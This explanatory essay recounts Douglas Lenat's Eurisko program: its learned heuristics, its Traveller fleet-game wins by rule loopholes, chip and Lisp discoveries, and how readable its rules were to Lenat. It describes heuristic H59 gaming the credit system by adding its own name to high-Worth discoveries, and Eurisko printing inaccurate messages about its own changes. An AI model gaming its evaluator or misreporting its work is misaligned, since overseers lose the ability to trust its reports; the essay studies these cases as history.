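### The H12 episode

Lenat also described how Eurisko learned from one of its own mistakes. The program had used a heuristic labelled H12 many times. One of Eurisko's general rules was that an operation with many successes is worth generalising. Heuristics counted as operations, so the program put "generalise H12" on an agenda.

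When Eurisko got to this task, one heuristic changed the AND joining the conditions in H12's quick check to OR. Suppose the quick check had required that the task be about examples *and* that the concept be a function. The new version would pass if either was true, so it would pass far more often.

It did pass far more often, but this achieved nothing. The full check was unchanged, and it accepted the new version in no more situations than before. The quick check took just as long to run as the old one. Eurisko detected the failure, deleted the new version and wrote several heuristics, any of which would have prevented the mistake. Lenat gives three:

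- Never replace AND with OR in an IF slot of a heuristic.
- Never generalise the quick check of a heuristic.
- Never change the main connective in any slot.

Eurisko couldn't tell from one failure which of these heuristics were right. The ban on changing connectives, for example, covered every slot in the system, though the evidence came from only one slot. Eurisko therefore put the new heuristics on probation, giving each only some chance of being followed and keeping detailed records of how well it performed. The ban on replacing AND with OR eventually became permanent, as did a variant of the ban on generalising quick checks.

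Lenat doesn't say what H12 advised, how long the probation lasted or what the records showed. His 1982 paper has a similar story with a different heuristic and a worse outcome. He renumbered his heuristics between papers, so H12 in the 1982 paper is a different rule. In the 1982 story, the quick check required that the task be to specialise a concept and that the program had not yet chosen a slot to change. Eurisko replaced the "and" joining these conditions with an operation that kept only the first. The altered heuristic then ran even when the program had already chosen a slot, and produced a continuous stream of new tasks.

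Eurisko deleted that heuristic too, and learned not to replace "and" with anything else when modifying an IF part. These could be two separate mishaps or two accounts of the same one. Lenat adds that the program built the new rule from existing templates, so it only had to fill in the form "never replace X with Y".

### A heuristic applied to itself

The heuristic in the 1982 story was to try more specialised versions of anything that is only occasionally useful. It was itself only occasionally useful, so Eurisko applied the heuristic to itself and produced 298 new heuristics, nearly all useless. Lenat then restarted the program from the beginning but kept the four new heuristics to which Eurisko had given the highest Worth.

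| New heuristics | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Potentially more useful than the original | 2 | 2 |
| Different in appearance but identical in effect | 4 | 4 |
| Same action in fewer situations | 180 | 9 |
| Too narrow ever to apply in practice | 107 | 20 |
| Harmful | 5 | 4 |
| **Total** | **298** | **39** |

One of the four was the rule about "and". Another limited changes to the slots that define what a heuristic does, and a third limited them to slots with high Worth. Before it had these rules, Eurisko sometimes "specialised" a heuristic by editing its English description, which did not change what the heuristic did. The last rule discarded new concepts whose defining slots matched those of an existing one.

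With these four heuristics in place, the number of tasks fell from 500 to 75, and the computer time from 34 minutes to 9. The hit rate rose from under 1 percent to about 5 percent. This is some of the clearest evidence that Eurisko's learned heuristics were useful, since the program itself had picked out the four. But the second run repeated the problem from which the program had learned them, so some improvement was to be expected, and the comparison can't show how much they would help with a new problem.

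The table also shows the limits of specialised slots. The first run already used them, and fewer than 2 percent of its new heuristics were harmful. Changes were no longer almost always destructive, but most were pointless.

### Compiled hindsight

Lenat called heuristics "compiled hindsight", meaning rules that would have brought a person or program to its present position sooner if they had been available. The rules from the H12 episode fit this description. It is harder to explain why advice drawn from the past should be useful in the future.

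Lenat argued that heuristics work because the world is continuous. To make this more precise, he imagined a function, Appropriateness, that gives a value for any action in any situation. He assumed that a small change in the action or the situation changes the value only slightly, and that the function stays much the same over time. If so, a similar action will probably work when the original one isn't available, and a rule that would have helped last time is worth keeping.

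He knew that this isn't strictly true. Nobody can compute the function, and situations don't line up neatly along a scale. His revised theory, which he pointed out is itself a heuristic, was that in a complicated and poorly understood world it is often useful to act as though the assumption holds.

Lenat also pictured each heuristic as a curve of its usefulness across a range of problems. "Draw a diagram" is very useful in geometry. In topology it is worse than useless, because the diagram usually has convenient properties that are not given in the problem. In more distant subjects its value is close to zero, since nobody would think of drawing one. The typical curve has a hump where the heuristic helps, a dip on either side where it seems to apply but misleads, and a flat line beyond that.

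When the program adds a condition to a heuristic, it cuts off part of the curve. This helps only if the cut removes a dip. Otherwise the new heuristic is no better than the old one and applies less often, as happened with 287 of the 298 in the first run.

Lenat had seen signs of this problem when he, Herbert Simon and Woody Bledsoe arranged AM's 243 heuristics from the most general to the most specific. Most of the intermediate ones were no more powerful than the general ones above them, and they reduced the collection to fewer than fifty heuristics on four levels. This cast doubt on whether a program could learn much by making heuristics slightly more specific.

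Lenat replied that a specialised heuristic may be better in some other respect, such as speed, even if its advice is no better. He added that heuristics can also come from analogy, which carries advice from one field to another, and he was surprised to find this as promising as specialising or generalising. But Greiner considered analogy the hardest of the three methods and acknowledged in his draft that he had little to say about it yet.

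The theory also helps explain the trouble with long blocks of Lisp. Even if similar actions have similar effects, similar pieces of code need not describe similar actions. Changing one word in a page of Lisp can turn good advice into nonsense. Specialised slots were meant to ensure that a small edit to a record would usually make only a small change to the advice. The network in the ships example has a version of this property without anyone designing a vocabulary, because a small enough change to a weight makes only a small change to the score.

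### What Eurisko's numbers were attached to

Eurisko also learned by adjusting numerical Worth values throughout each run. These values affected which tasks it took up, which heuristics it tried first and which ones survived. In one case, a slow heuristic, applied to itself, produced a copy whose quick check also required plenty of spare computer time. Lenat reports that the copy's Worth rose with use while the original's fell, until Eurisko archived the original.

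Worth values and a neural network's weights differ in degree, not in kind. Both are numbers that change with experience and affect later behaviour, but each Worth belongs to a named unit, such as a weapon, a heuristic or a kind of slot, whose contents a reader can look up. In this respect, a Worth resembles a coefficient in Samuel's checkers program, which multiplied a measurement that Samuel had defined himself.

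The Worth numbers also held less of the knowledge than a neural network's weights do. With equal starting Worths, AM was slower but still made largely the same discoveries, whereas setting all the weights in a trained network to the same value would destroy nearly everything it had learned. The comparison is loose because Lenat estimated AM's starting Worths himself, while a network learns its weights. Still, in both AM and Eurisko, most of the knowledge was in the units, and Worth mainly helped to decide what to use first.

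Backpropagation adjusts every weight with one formula, based on the error in the output. In Eurisko, individual heuristics changed Worth by amounts written into them, like the 10, 50 and 20 percent in the heuristic for rare tests. A person could read why a particular change had happened, but Eurisko had no common measure of error to guarantee that the changes added up to an improvement. Some heuristics raised their own Worth without doing anything useful.

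MyWorth was a single number that combined several things, including how much computer time a unit had wasted and how many interesting analogies had come from it. Nobody could work out the reasons for a concept's value of 400 from the label and number alone, although Eurisko kept a separate record of each time it had worked on the concept and what had come of it.

Eurisko could wrongly explain why a Worth had changed. After the Worth of energy guns fell, it produced the heuristic that a weapon with no chance of hitting at some range is probably not worth having in large numbers. Energy guns can't hit anything at long range, so the explanation fitted the facts. Lenat thought the heuristic was good, but ships with energy guns had been losing mainly because their opponents had bought thicker armour.

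## What did Eurisko achieve, and how much of it was Lenat's work?

Eurisko's best-known success was in Trillion Credit Squadron, a fleet game based on the science-fiction game Traveller. Lenat entered fleets designed with Eurisko in the tournaments at the Origins games convention in 1981 and 1982, and won both. Eurisko also exposed a fault in the Lisp system it ran on, made modest progress in mathematics, and contributed to a new chip component that a Stanford laboratory built. People did part of the work in all these fields, but they seldom reported exactly which part.

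### A trillion credits to spend

Each player had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet, under rules that ran to more than a hundred pages. Every ship had about 50 parameters, such as size, armour, agility, weapons and fuel. With roughly ten values for each parameter, about 10⁵⁰ ships were possible, and a fleet could contain up to 100 different ones. The battles needed few decisions, so the better design usually won.

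Lenat typed in three heuristics for running simulated battles and the 146 units that described the game. He also supplied a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships, each fairly fast, moderately armoured and built around one huge gun. According to Lenat, the game's designers had also concluded that about twenty giant ships were best, after modelling the game with linear programming, a standard method for finding the best choice within a set of limits.

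Eurisko varied the number of ships, their sizes and their weapons, threw out illegal designs, ran battles between the rest, and drew design rules from the results. The changes were random at first, but Eurisko soon found that more ships, smaller ships and thicker armour were better, and it used these findings to guide later changes. Over many battles the ships became slower and more heavily armoured, and large numbers of small missile weapons replaced the huge guns.

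The first fleet took about a month. *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* (Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, 1982) reports that Lenat left the program running every night in June 1981 on one or more Xerox workstations. According to Johnson, it simulated about 10,000 battles, each lasting between 2 and 30 minutes. By the time Lenat wrote his main paper on Eurisko, the fleet work had used 1,300 hours of computer time.

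The most general rule to come out of this was the "nearly extreme" heuristic, which was to set almost any parameter close to, but not at, one end of its range. For example, the main ships had an agility of 2, just above the minimum, and the fleet had 96 ships when the limit was 100. If the rule is right, a designer can consider two values for each parameter instead of ten, which cuts the number of ship designs to consider from 10⁵⁰ to about 10¹⁵.

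The ships also carried just one of each type of small weapon. Most had a single laser among their 50 or so weapon batteries. The laser was useless in combat and was there to absorb a hit that might otherwise have damaged a useful weapon.

### The 1981 tournament

The game's own magazine published the winning fleet. *HG Starships*, a collection of players' messages from 1995 by Munn, Clark and colleagues, lists the same numbers of ships. The roles below are partly players' later interpretations.

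| Class | Number | Tons each | Likely role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | 75 | 11,100 | Slow, heavily armoured missile ship |
| Garter | 4 | 12,000 | Tanker or transport |
| Cisor | 4 | 19,980 | Carrier of a large gun |
| Queller | 3 | 19,600 | Killer of small, agile ships |
| Wasp | 7 | 1,000 | Small, agile ship that was very hard to hit |
| Bee | 3 | 99 | Small fighter |

Most opponents brought about twenty ships with a huge gun each, light armour and many energy weapons. Lenat describes how a typical battle went:

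| Exchanges of fire | Opponent's ships left | Eurisko's ships left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 96 |
| 1 | 15 | 81 |
| 2 | 11 | 70 |
| 4 | 1 | 46 |

The opponent's huge guns could destroy a ship with one shot, but each could destroy only about one ship at a time. In the first exchange, Eurisko's fleet lost three ships for every one it sank, but this was only 16 percent of its ships, while the opponent lost 25 percent. The opponent's next volley was therefore weakened proportionally more than Eurisko's, and one more exchange finished the opponent off.

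The second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing. Later opponents gave up in the first or second exchange, until the final. The opponent's fleet in that match also had heavy armour, low agility and few large weapons, and Lenat won with a ship that never had to fight.

The idea came from an accident in the simulations, when one fleet had lost everything except a lifeboat so agile that nothing could hit it. The tournament rules allowed players to withdraw damaged ships and repair them while others held the front line, so a player with one unhittable ship could never quite lose. Eurisko then looked for a way to destroy such a ship, in case an opponent had one. It found a design with no armour, the slowest possible engines, the largest possible computer and one enormous accelerator gun. Players usually ignored this gun because it could not damage thick armour, but it was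 very easy to aim.

The other finalist had neither kind of ship. Lenat told him that if Eurisko's fleet began to lose, he would send the unhittable ship forward, repair the rest and start again, as many times as necessary. The opponent did a few calculations and surrendered.

Lenat's best example of a loophole is in the rule for crew losses. A hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 to 100 or from 82 to 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. No ship in the list of the 1981 fleet has a crew of 101, and the main ship has 131, so this trick may belong to another design.

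Lenat wrote that the win made Eurisko the top-ranked player in the United States. The hobby blog post *Note to Self* (2025) lists two other Trillion Credit Squadron competitions that year, in New Jersey and Wisconsin. Other people won them with conventional fleets, and there was no national play-off. Eurisko's fleet would probably have beaten both winning fleets, given how it did against similar ones at Origins.

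### What survived the rule changes

The organisers were unhappy with the result and changed the rules to ban repairs during battle, which made the unhittable ship almost useless. Lenat told Johnson that the final rules for 1982 came out only about a week before the tournament, and that in the first year Eurisko would have needed more than a week to find a winning design.

By 1982 Eurisko had rules to start from. It used the "nearly extreme" heuristic to design a ship with practically no defence, which led its opponent in that year's final to resign without firing. Most of the new fleet was very fast and had no armour, the opposite of the previous year's fleet. Lenat reported that experienced players jeered at both fleets.

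An earlier test came in February 1982, at a regional tournament near San Francisco. The organisers announced a dozen rule changes a couple of days beforehand. One made the winner the player who did the most damage in money terms, and another limited battles to 40 exchanges of fire. Eurisko came up with a large ship with huge weapons and no defences. The fleet had 40 of them, one to send forward in each exchange. The opponent sank each one, but the opponent's losses cost more because defences made up most of the price of a normal ship. The fleet took two days to design and won the tournament.

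These wins are the best evidence that Eurisko's learned rules were useful beyond the problem that produced them. The heuristic that carried over was a rather loose guide, though. It recommended nearly extreme values, but a ship with no armour at all is fully extreme, and the heuristic didn't specify which end of the range to choose. Eurisko had to work that out again in the simulator under each new set of rules. Lenat had also spent months learning about the game by then, and nobody tested how quickly he could have found the new designs using the simulator without the stored rules.

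He did not enter in 1983. The organisers had told him that if he entered and won again, they would end the tournaments.

### Sixty percent Lenat

Lenat estimated that he deserved about 60 percent of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40 percent. After every 12 hours or so of computer time, he read through the results, deleted heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. He credited the program with all the innovative designs and design rules, and with recognising the importance of most of them. He said that he recognised the importance of the rest and removed faulty rules that would have wasted a great deal of time.

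Eurisko produced the unhittable lifeboat by accident, and it seems to be one of the ideas that Lenat had to rescue. His 1983 paper describes how the accident became a design rule, but not who saw its value. However, Lenat and colleagues wrote a year earlier that Eurisko had not fully appreciated it, and that they "made sure to include" such a ship in the final fleet.

Lenat also wrote that neither he nor Eurisko could have won alone. If so, the percentages don't measure anything definite, because the tournament would have been lost without either contribution. His choices each morning determined what the program built on the following night. A run from the same starting fleet, with nobody deleting or rewarding anything, would show how much those choices mattered, but he did not report one.

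The runner-up in 1981 had a similar but less extreme fleet, and the specialist ship made the difference in the final. *Note to Self* points out that the runner-up's fleet would probably have beaten the conventional ones too. Nothing is known about how the runner-up designed it, but someone without Eurisko could evidently come up with the basic idea of many small, heavily armoured ships.

### Could a simple simulator have won?

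In 2013 a post on the discussion site LessWrong, *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, suggested that the win might have had more to do with the game than with Eurisko, since anyone who simulated enough battles on a computer might have found a winning fleet. The post proposed testing this with standard methods such as genetic programming, which repeatedly makes random changes to programs or designs and keeps the best. If these methods failed, that would be evidence that Eurisko had something special. Nobody in the discussion reported trying it. One commenter compared the game to Risk, where playing quickly on a computer made it much easier to notice the value of holding Australia early.

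Lenat anticipated this objection, arguing that with so many possible fleets, neither a systematic search nor random sampling was likely to work. His argument applies to a program that tries unrelated designs one after another, but not to one that keeps each winner and varies it slightly, because that program doesn't search the whole space. Eurisko's own random changes had been enough to reveal that armour and numbers helped. The designers' linear programming model isn't a good test either, because it was a different method.

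Experienced players have argued about the same question in *Eurisko and TCS*, a thread on a Traveller forum. One player, who had written a battle simulator, thought it would be enough to fight fleets against each other and adjust them. Another objected that a program also has to make tactical decisions, such as keeping the Quellers back until the enemy sends out a lone agile ship. That is difficult for a simulator, but it mattered little in 1981 because the specialist ships stayed out of the fighting, and in the final Lenat explained the tactics himself.

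A commenter on the LessWrong post thought Lenat won because most entrants came to play a role, while he played as a "munchkin", gamers' slang for someone who exploits the rules at the expense of the spirit of the game. The fleet was useless outside the tournament. A player quoted by Munn and colleagues noticed that none of its ships could jump between star systems without external fuel tanks. In a longer campaign, an enemy could shoot the tanks off, withdraw, and wait 30 days for the ships to run out of power.

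Lenat would have agreed with much of this. He wrote that Eurisko had found loopholes rather than principles of naval design, and that most human entrants relied on rules that work in real life. He thought the program's lack of common sense helped because it had few preconceptions about how a fleet should look. So ignoring realism was partly Eurisko's contribution, but this doesn't show that the program was necessary, since a person can decide to ignore realism too.

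The opposition may also have been weak. One player in the forum thread argued that few entrants were willing to spend weeks on calculations, especially with pen and paper. Another replied that wargamers were used to long rulebooks and that by 1982 they had had a full year to study the system. But entrants had only about a week with the final rules, which favoured whoever could redesign a fleet fastest. A good simulator would have given Lenat that advantage even without learned heuristics.

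Simulation probably explains a large part of the 1981 win. The game suited simulation, early random changes were already improving the designs, and a human rival had reached a similar design. The learned rules more plausibly explain the quick redesigns of 1982, but there is no comparison with a plain simulator for those either.

### The most sophisticated self-improving AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, described Eurisko as possibly "the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built". *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a LessWrong post, quotes this and asks whether Eurisko might have been a case of Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from the people around him. The post complains that nobody had reproduced Lenat's results in almost thirty years and that he had refused requests for the source code.

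The comparison with Clever Hans is partly fair, because Lenat's daily rewards and deletions were a kind of cue. But Hans could do nothing once the cues stopped, whereas Eurisko's fleets beat other people's fleets in a public tournament. This makes the Traveller results more solid than AM's discoveries in mathematics, which Lenat had judged himself, though we can't tell from the tournament how the designs came about.

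It is also weak evidence of self-improvement, because most of what Eurisko learned for the game was about ships rather than how to learn. Better evidence for Yudkowsky's view comes from the experiment in which four learned heuristics helped Eurisko produce a larger share of useful ones, though most of the new heuristics were still useless. Yudkowsky was comparing Eurisko with other programs, so his claim could have been true in 2009 even if Eurisko improved itself only slightly. In a comment under the post, he called Eurisko a first step towards dangerous self-modifying programs but said it had not gone far enough to be dangerous itself.

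In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO found in public archives*, White_Flame describes finding the code in late 2023 among Lenat's Stanford files, which had been password-protected until his death. Another enthusiast soon had Eurisko running with almost no changes. According to the forum post *Eurisko lives*, the people working on the code promised to release the Traveller material later. The discovery shows that Eurisko existed, which some had doubted. It doesn't settle how much of the achievement was Lenat's own work, because the code alone can't show what he deleted or rewarded each morning.

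### A chip component that worked

Eurisko's other main success was designing three-dimensional chips, which have several stacked layers of circuitry. Few people had experience with this in 1981, so the program could try designs without competing against experts. James Gibbons, whose Stanford laboratory had made some of the first such chips, worked on the project with Lenat and William Sutherland.

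In the team's first experiment, Eurisko assembled regions of silicon and simulated how electric charge moved through them. It soon produced well-known devices, including common types of transistor. The team was not impressed, because they had chosen the building blocks with those devices in mind. Going further would have meant adding much more physics, so they moved to a simpler model in which a device is a block of equal cubes, or tiles, of five materials.

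For the second experiment, Eurisko generated small blocks of tiles without heuristics to guide it, at a rate of one every 0.9 seconds. In thousands of hours it found little of use. It did report a very compact flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit, but the design didn't seem to work. The team bought coloured bathroom tiles to model the designs, and found that Eurisko had introduced a bug into its own code that made it treat the right-hand edge of the block as joined to the left-hand edge, upside down. The circuit would work if someone gave it a half twist and joined the ends to make a Möbius strip, but nobody could have manufactured that economically.

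In the third experiment the team let Eurisko use about a hundred heuristics, including general ones from its work in other fields. One heuristic, to make a useful structure more symmetrical, led to six valuable devices among the first twelve the program produced.

The starting point was a simple switch. It had a channel tile between two tiles of silicon treated to carry negative charge (n tiles), and a metal tile above the channel. Current flows between the n tiles when the voltage on the metal is high. With silicon treated to carry positive charge (p tiles) instead, current flows when the voltage is low.

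Eurisko made the switch symmetrical by adding a second metal tile below the channel. With n tiles, current then flows if either metal is high, which is the logical operation OR. With p tiles, it flows unless both are high, which is NAND. The twelfth device combined the two. A pair of n tiles and a pair of p tiles share one channel, at right angles to each other, between the same two pieces of metal:

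| Upper metal | Lower metal | Current between n tiles (OR) | Current between p tiles (NAND) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | No | Yes |
| Low | High | Yes | Yes |
| High | Low | Yes | Yes |
| High | High | Yes | No |

In the two middle rows, both currents cross inside the same channel tile. Lenat and colleagues wrote that this was very hard to believe possible before they saw the design. The devices also fit together side by side and on top of one another, sharing tiles, so each device in a large array needs only one tile of each material. Gibbons made working examples in his laboratory in April 1982. *Prospects for Expert Systems in CAD* (Stefik and de Kleer, 1983) illustrated the device as a discovery by Eurisko.

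This device is a more convincing discovery than the loopholes in the fleet game because it worked in real silicon. But people chose the tile model and gave the program a switch that was two symmetrical additions away from the answer. Lenat and colleagues do not say whether a person or Eurisko wrote the symmetry heuristic. Gibbons had already invented another device in the series, which shows that the method led to sensible designs and that an expert could reach some of them without it.

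Lenat and colleagues first put the success rate of the unguided search at less than one good device in a billion, then at one in 10,000. The first figure can't be a direct count, because at 0.9 seconds per design, even 10,000 hours would cover only 40 million designs. With heuristics, the rate was one in 10. Each design then took about 30 seconds, but finding a valuable device would take only 5 minutes, compared with two and a half hours at the one-in-10,000 rate.

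Lenat's 1983 paper gives a much lower rate of about one interesting device per 500 plausible candidates. He doesn't explain the difference. The earlier figure may reflect a lucky start, since half of the first dozen devices came from one heuristic applied to one switch. By then the chip work had taken about ten times as much computer time as the fleets.

### Mathematics without a breakthrough

Eurisko's work in mathematics began with the same set theory as AM's and later included number theory. It had about 200 concepts to work with. In about 500 hours it considered another thousand and rated 200 of them interesting, and the people who checked those 200 agreed. They included 11 heuristics and 7 new kinds of slot.

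One heuristic was to look for a fast way to compute a function's inverse. Eurisko derived it from its work with multiplication, which is quick although its inverse is slow. Three of the new slots let heuristics check whether a new function was trivial. They were needed because so many new functions were close to one that always gives the same answer, one that returns its input unchanged, or the function Eurisko had started from.

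Lenat reported that "no powerful new heuristics" specific to set theory or number theory came out of this. He suggested that mathematicians had already explored the area too thoroughly, or that he had organised the program's mathematical knowledge too traditionally. He had also improved many of the number theory concepts by hand after Eurisko found them, for instance by replacing a slow factoring method with a fast one. One new concept in five was interesting, which was better than AM at its worst but well below AM's early rate. The comparison is rough because Eurisko also spent about a quarter of its time trying to produce heuristics and slots.

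### Finding a bug in Lisp

Eurisko also studied Lisp, the language it was written in. Lenat made units for 200 common Lisp functions, including two tests called EQ and EQUAL. EQ checks whether two things are the same object in memory, while EQUAL checks whether they have the same contents, as two copies of a list would. EQ is faster, and any two things that pass it should also pass EQUAL.

Nobody had told Eurisko how EQ and EQUAL were related. It collected examples of both and conjectured, correctly, that EQ was a special case of EQUAL. A heuristic then led it to try EQ first whenever it needed EQUAL, in case that saved time. It did, which surprised Lenat, because a well-written EQUAL can recognise identical objects quickly. A small bug in that version of Lisp had made EQUAL unnecessarily slow on identical objects, and the people responsible for the language fixed the bug at once.

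Eurisko then went through its own code, replacing EQUAL with EQ in some places and EQ with EQUAL in others. Most replacements of EQUAL with EQ caused bugs, most replacements of EQ with EQUAL achieved nothing, and a few changes were improvements. It also found the objects that are EQUAL only when they are EQ, which are atoms, the basic indivisible objects of Lisp. Its next experiments overwrote part of the atoms' internal data and wrecked the system it was running in.

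Eurisko learned a more careful rule about AND from other mistakes. AND can join two independent conditions, and removing one may give a useful, more general test. It can also join two steps that have to happen in order. If the first step checks that something is a list and the second looks inside it, removing the first can crash the program. As with heuristics, Eurisko's changes to code succeeded only where the code was already divided into units. The EQUAL bug is still a good result for Eurisko, because it was a real fault that the program's author didn't know about.

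### Thicker fur and smaller ears

In a simulation of biological evolution, Eurisko learned which changes to an animal tended to go well together. When the better animals often had two changes together, later mutations were more likely to make both. In a single generation, this could give an animal thicker fur, more fat, whiter fur and smaller ears. Lenat reported that evolution hardly progressed when mutations were random but progressed quickly when heuristics guided them. He did not claim that real evolution works this way. The result supports his view that guidance can matter a great deal, but he gave no figures. He also did not publish the same comparison for the fleets, which would have answered the sceptics.

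### The fields that suited Eurisko

Lenat listed conditions that would make a field suitable for a program like Eurisko. People should have explored the field as little as possible, so that easy discoveries remain. The program must also be able to run or simulate experiments. He thought exobiology, the study of life beyond Earth, met the first condition perfectly but failed the second. A simulator limits what the program can learn. A program using a simulator based on Newton's physics might rediscover Newton's laws but could never discover Einstein's.

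The field should have too many possibilities for a person to search by hand, but good ones can't be too rare. Lenat thought one interesting chip device in 500 was about right. At one in five, nobody would need the program, and at one in a billion, it would have no hope of finding them on 1980s computers. The field should also have many kinds of objects and operations, and plenty of useful heuristics but no complete method for solving its problems. Finally, the language for describing its concepts has to suit them, so that small changes to a description often give something meaningful. A field that meets these conditions to an extreme will have no human experts, and even the heuristics a program finds there may be new.

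Lenat judged that the fleet game and three-dimensional chips met the conditions best, and that Eurisko had found its most valuable results there. He acknowledged that this was "an admittedly circular argument", because he had drawn the conditions from these same successes and failures. For example, he had blamed the failure in mathematics on the well-explored subject and the unsuitable representation, and each explanation matches one of his conditions. Only work in new fields could test the conditions. They also don't separate Eurisko from simpler programs, because making random changes and keeping the winners may work well too in a field with a fast simulator, little human competition and good designs that aren't too rare.

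## What could Eurisko's users see, understand and correct?

Lenat could correct Eurisko's rules each morning because he could read them. The program also recorded where each rule came from and how it had performed, and could show why it was working on its current task. It is less clear how far this helped anyone predict what the program would do, and nearly all the evidence comes from Lenat himself.

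### What a rule's record contained

The unit that Lenat printed for loosening rarely true tests has an English sentence for people as well as the Lisp code that the program ran. When the heuristic applied, Eurisko could print this sentence with the name of the actual test filled in. The unit also gives a creation date, 11:30 on 1 June 1978, and an origin, as a specialised version of a rule for modifying tests. It keeps a tally of results too:

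| Result | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 1 | 1 |
| Conjectures | 3 | 1 |
| New tasks | 2 | 0 |

A reader could see from this that the rule's Worth of 600 rested on very little experience.

When Eurisko made a unit itself, the unit's MyCreator slot held the name of the heuristic that created it. Johnson says that every entry was Lenat's name when the fleet work began, but that heuristics' names became more and more common. So anyone who found a bad rule could look up the heuristic that had produced it and check what else that heuristic had made.

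The slots also made editing easier, because a menu could show a user what kinds of information a unit might hold. Lenat estimated that a slot for the number of good conjectures let a user record that there were three about prime numbers with one keystroke instead of 40.

### Asking the program what it was doing

A user could ask what the function now running was for, how long it usually took and why the program had called it, according to Lenat. Each task also came with its reasons. A log that Lenat (1981) saved from the early hours of 20 March shows how this worked:

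1. Eurisko had no examples of perfect squares, so heuristic H7 proposed finding some. The task had a rating of 825, and the reason given was that studying a concept requires data about instances of it.
2. The task stalled because the program had no recorded cases of squaring a number. Heuristic H10 proposed collecting some, and Eurisko found 200.
3. Eurisko returned to the first task, now rated 412, with a note that it had suspended the task to gather those cases. It then found 200 perfect squares.

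A reader can follow each step and see which heuristic was behind it.

The user controlled how much the program printed by setting a number called Verbosity, which people running Lenat's recovered code can still set from 0 to 100. The log began with Verbosity at 23. Later the user, presumably Lenat, raised it to 99, and the program began to report which slot of which heuristic had applied or failed. It reported that part of H10 had failed "for some reason", but didn't explain why. Two tasks later, Eurisko started listing every heuristic that did not apply to perfect squares. The user interrupted it at the fifteenth and set Verbosity back to 23.

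Lenat wanted Eurisko to determine how much to explain. He thought that telling people what they already knew was as bad as leaving out what they needed. The program therefore had units that described individual users, groups of users and people in general. If a user wrote *j* for the square root of −1, Eurisko inferred that the user was probably an engineer, who would be comfortable with large equations. If a new user pressed control-T while the program was starting, it inferred that the user knew other computer systems and was impatient. Lenat acknowledged that these units still held little information and that the program had very few heuristics for building or testing its models of users.

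Users could make requests but not give orders. A request to change a concept became a task with a very high rating, but tasks with higher ratings could still come first. Lenat thought AI researchers enjoyed seeing a program keep control but mathematicians did not, so with mathematicians Eurisko acted as though it were subservient.

In the March log, the user intervened more directly, interrupting Lisp itself because the run had apparently stuck in an endless loop. He opened heuristics H12 and H2 in an editor, then traced the trouble to an ordinary Lisp function that checked whether a list had any repeated items. The function went through the list one item at a time but had no instruction to stop at the end. Nobody could have found this fault by reading the heuristics, because it was in the code underneath them. The user added a stopping instruction, ran into a few more errors, and then forced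 the function to return an answer so that the run could continue.

### Explanations that misled

The same log shows that a readable explanation could still be a poor guide to the rule. Eurisko spent much of the run making new versions of H1, a heuristic with the short description "Specialize a sometimes-useful action". In one version, it deleted the word "a" from this description, counted the result as a new heuristic and scheduled a search for cases where it applied. In another, it changed a 13 to a 9 in the code for printing a message, which apparently affected only how high Verbosity had to be for the message to appear.

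When Eurisko came back to H1, it had five new versions of that heuristic. All six heuristics then applied to H1, and the program printed the same long sentence six times without showing which heuristic was responsible each time. The reader had to find that out from the credits on the tasks that followed.

Some of Eurisko's messages were wrong. In one case it reported replacing "H1" with "H1-4" inside a rule, but the new code printed just below contains "H1-2". A user who read only the message would have misunderstood the change.

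Asking for more detail could also change what the program did. According to code printed in the log, the default limit on a search for examples was the task's rating multiplied by a number called UserImpatience and by a factor that grew with Verbosity. Raising Verbosity from 23 to 99 increased that factor from 4 to 6, so a user who did this to watch a search more closely also raised the search's limit by half.

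### What reading made possible

Lenat's daily reading was part of the work for which he claimed 60 percent of the credit in the fleet game. A person reading the rules could reject an obviously foolish one much faster than Eurisko could test it. Eurisko detected that heuristics took much longer to run on other heuristics than on ordinary concepts, and Lenat explained that a single test of a heuristic might require creating and testing a dozen concepts.

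But it was hard to know which rules should be deleted. Lenat rewarded heuristics that he understood, so one that worked for a reason he hadn't noticed would have been at a disadvantage. He did not report restoring any deleted rules to see whether the program did better with them.

Lenat made a safer kind of correction when he replaced a slow factoring method with a fast one. He knew what the old method was for, and anyone could check that the new one gave the same factors. This was not the case with the lime in the rules for chemical spills. Eurisko's heuristics also did not depend on how the program computed a value, so they did not need to change.

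People also had to intervene when Eurisko applied a heuristic to itself. The four heuristics kept from the first run did not block the harmful new rules, and Lenat reported that the only way to stop the program from considering these rules was to write more heuristics by hand.

Eurisko could reuse the "nearly extreme" heuristic under the 1982 tournament rules because it had stored the heuristic separately from the 1981 fleet. This reuse is weaker evidence for the value of reading heuristics, because Eurisko applied the heuristic itself and Lenat does not say that anyone had to read it first.

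### H59, the heuristic that took credit for other discoveries

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999 out of a possible 1000. Lenat and his colleagues were excited, but when they examined it they could not see what made it so good. By monitoring it carefully, they found that whenever the program made a conjecture with high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

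Lenat's 1982 paper describes what is probably the same heuristic. Just before Eurisko assigned credit and blame, the heuristic went through all the new concepts and put its own name on those with high Worth, though it had done no real work. Lenat remarked that in the long run this policy "fails to lead to better results."

This is an early case of evaluator gaming, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what it was meant to reward. Eurisko favoured heuristics with high Worth, so a heuristic that happened to collect undeserved credit would survive and run more often, without any intention to cheat.

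Lenat does not explain how H59 arose, but the March log shows that Eurisko's ordinary changes could affect which heuristic got credit. H1 contained an instruction to credit H1 for the tasks it proposed. In the new version with the misleading message, Eurisko had changed this instruction to credit H1-2 instead. That change was probably harmless, but credit depended on code that Eurisko was free to alter.

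H59 was hard to understand because its effect depended on the rest of the system. A reader could see that it wrote a name in a slot, but to see why that mattered, they also had to know that other code would later use the names to assign Worth, and that H59 ran just before that code. Eurisko's records were also misleading, because they listed H59 as a contributor to many of the best discoveries. Once the team had watched H59 run, though, they could describe the fault in one sentence and see that H59 hadn't made those discoveries.

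### Why an ordinary safeguard was not enough

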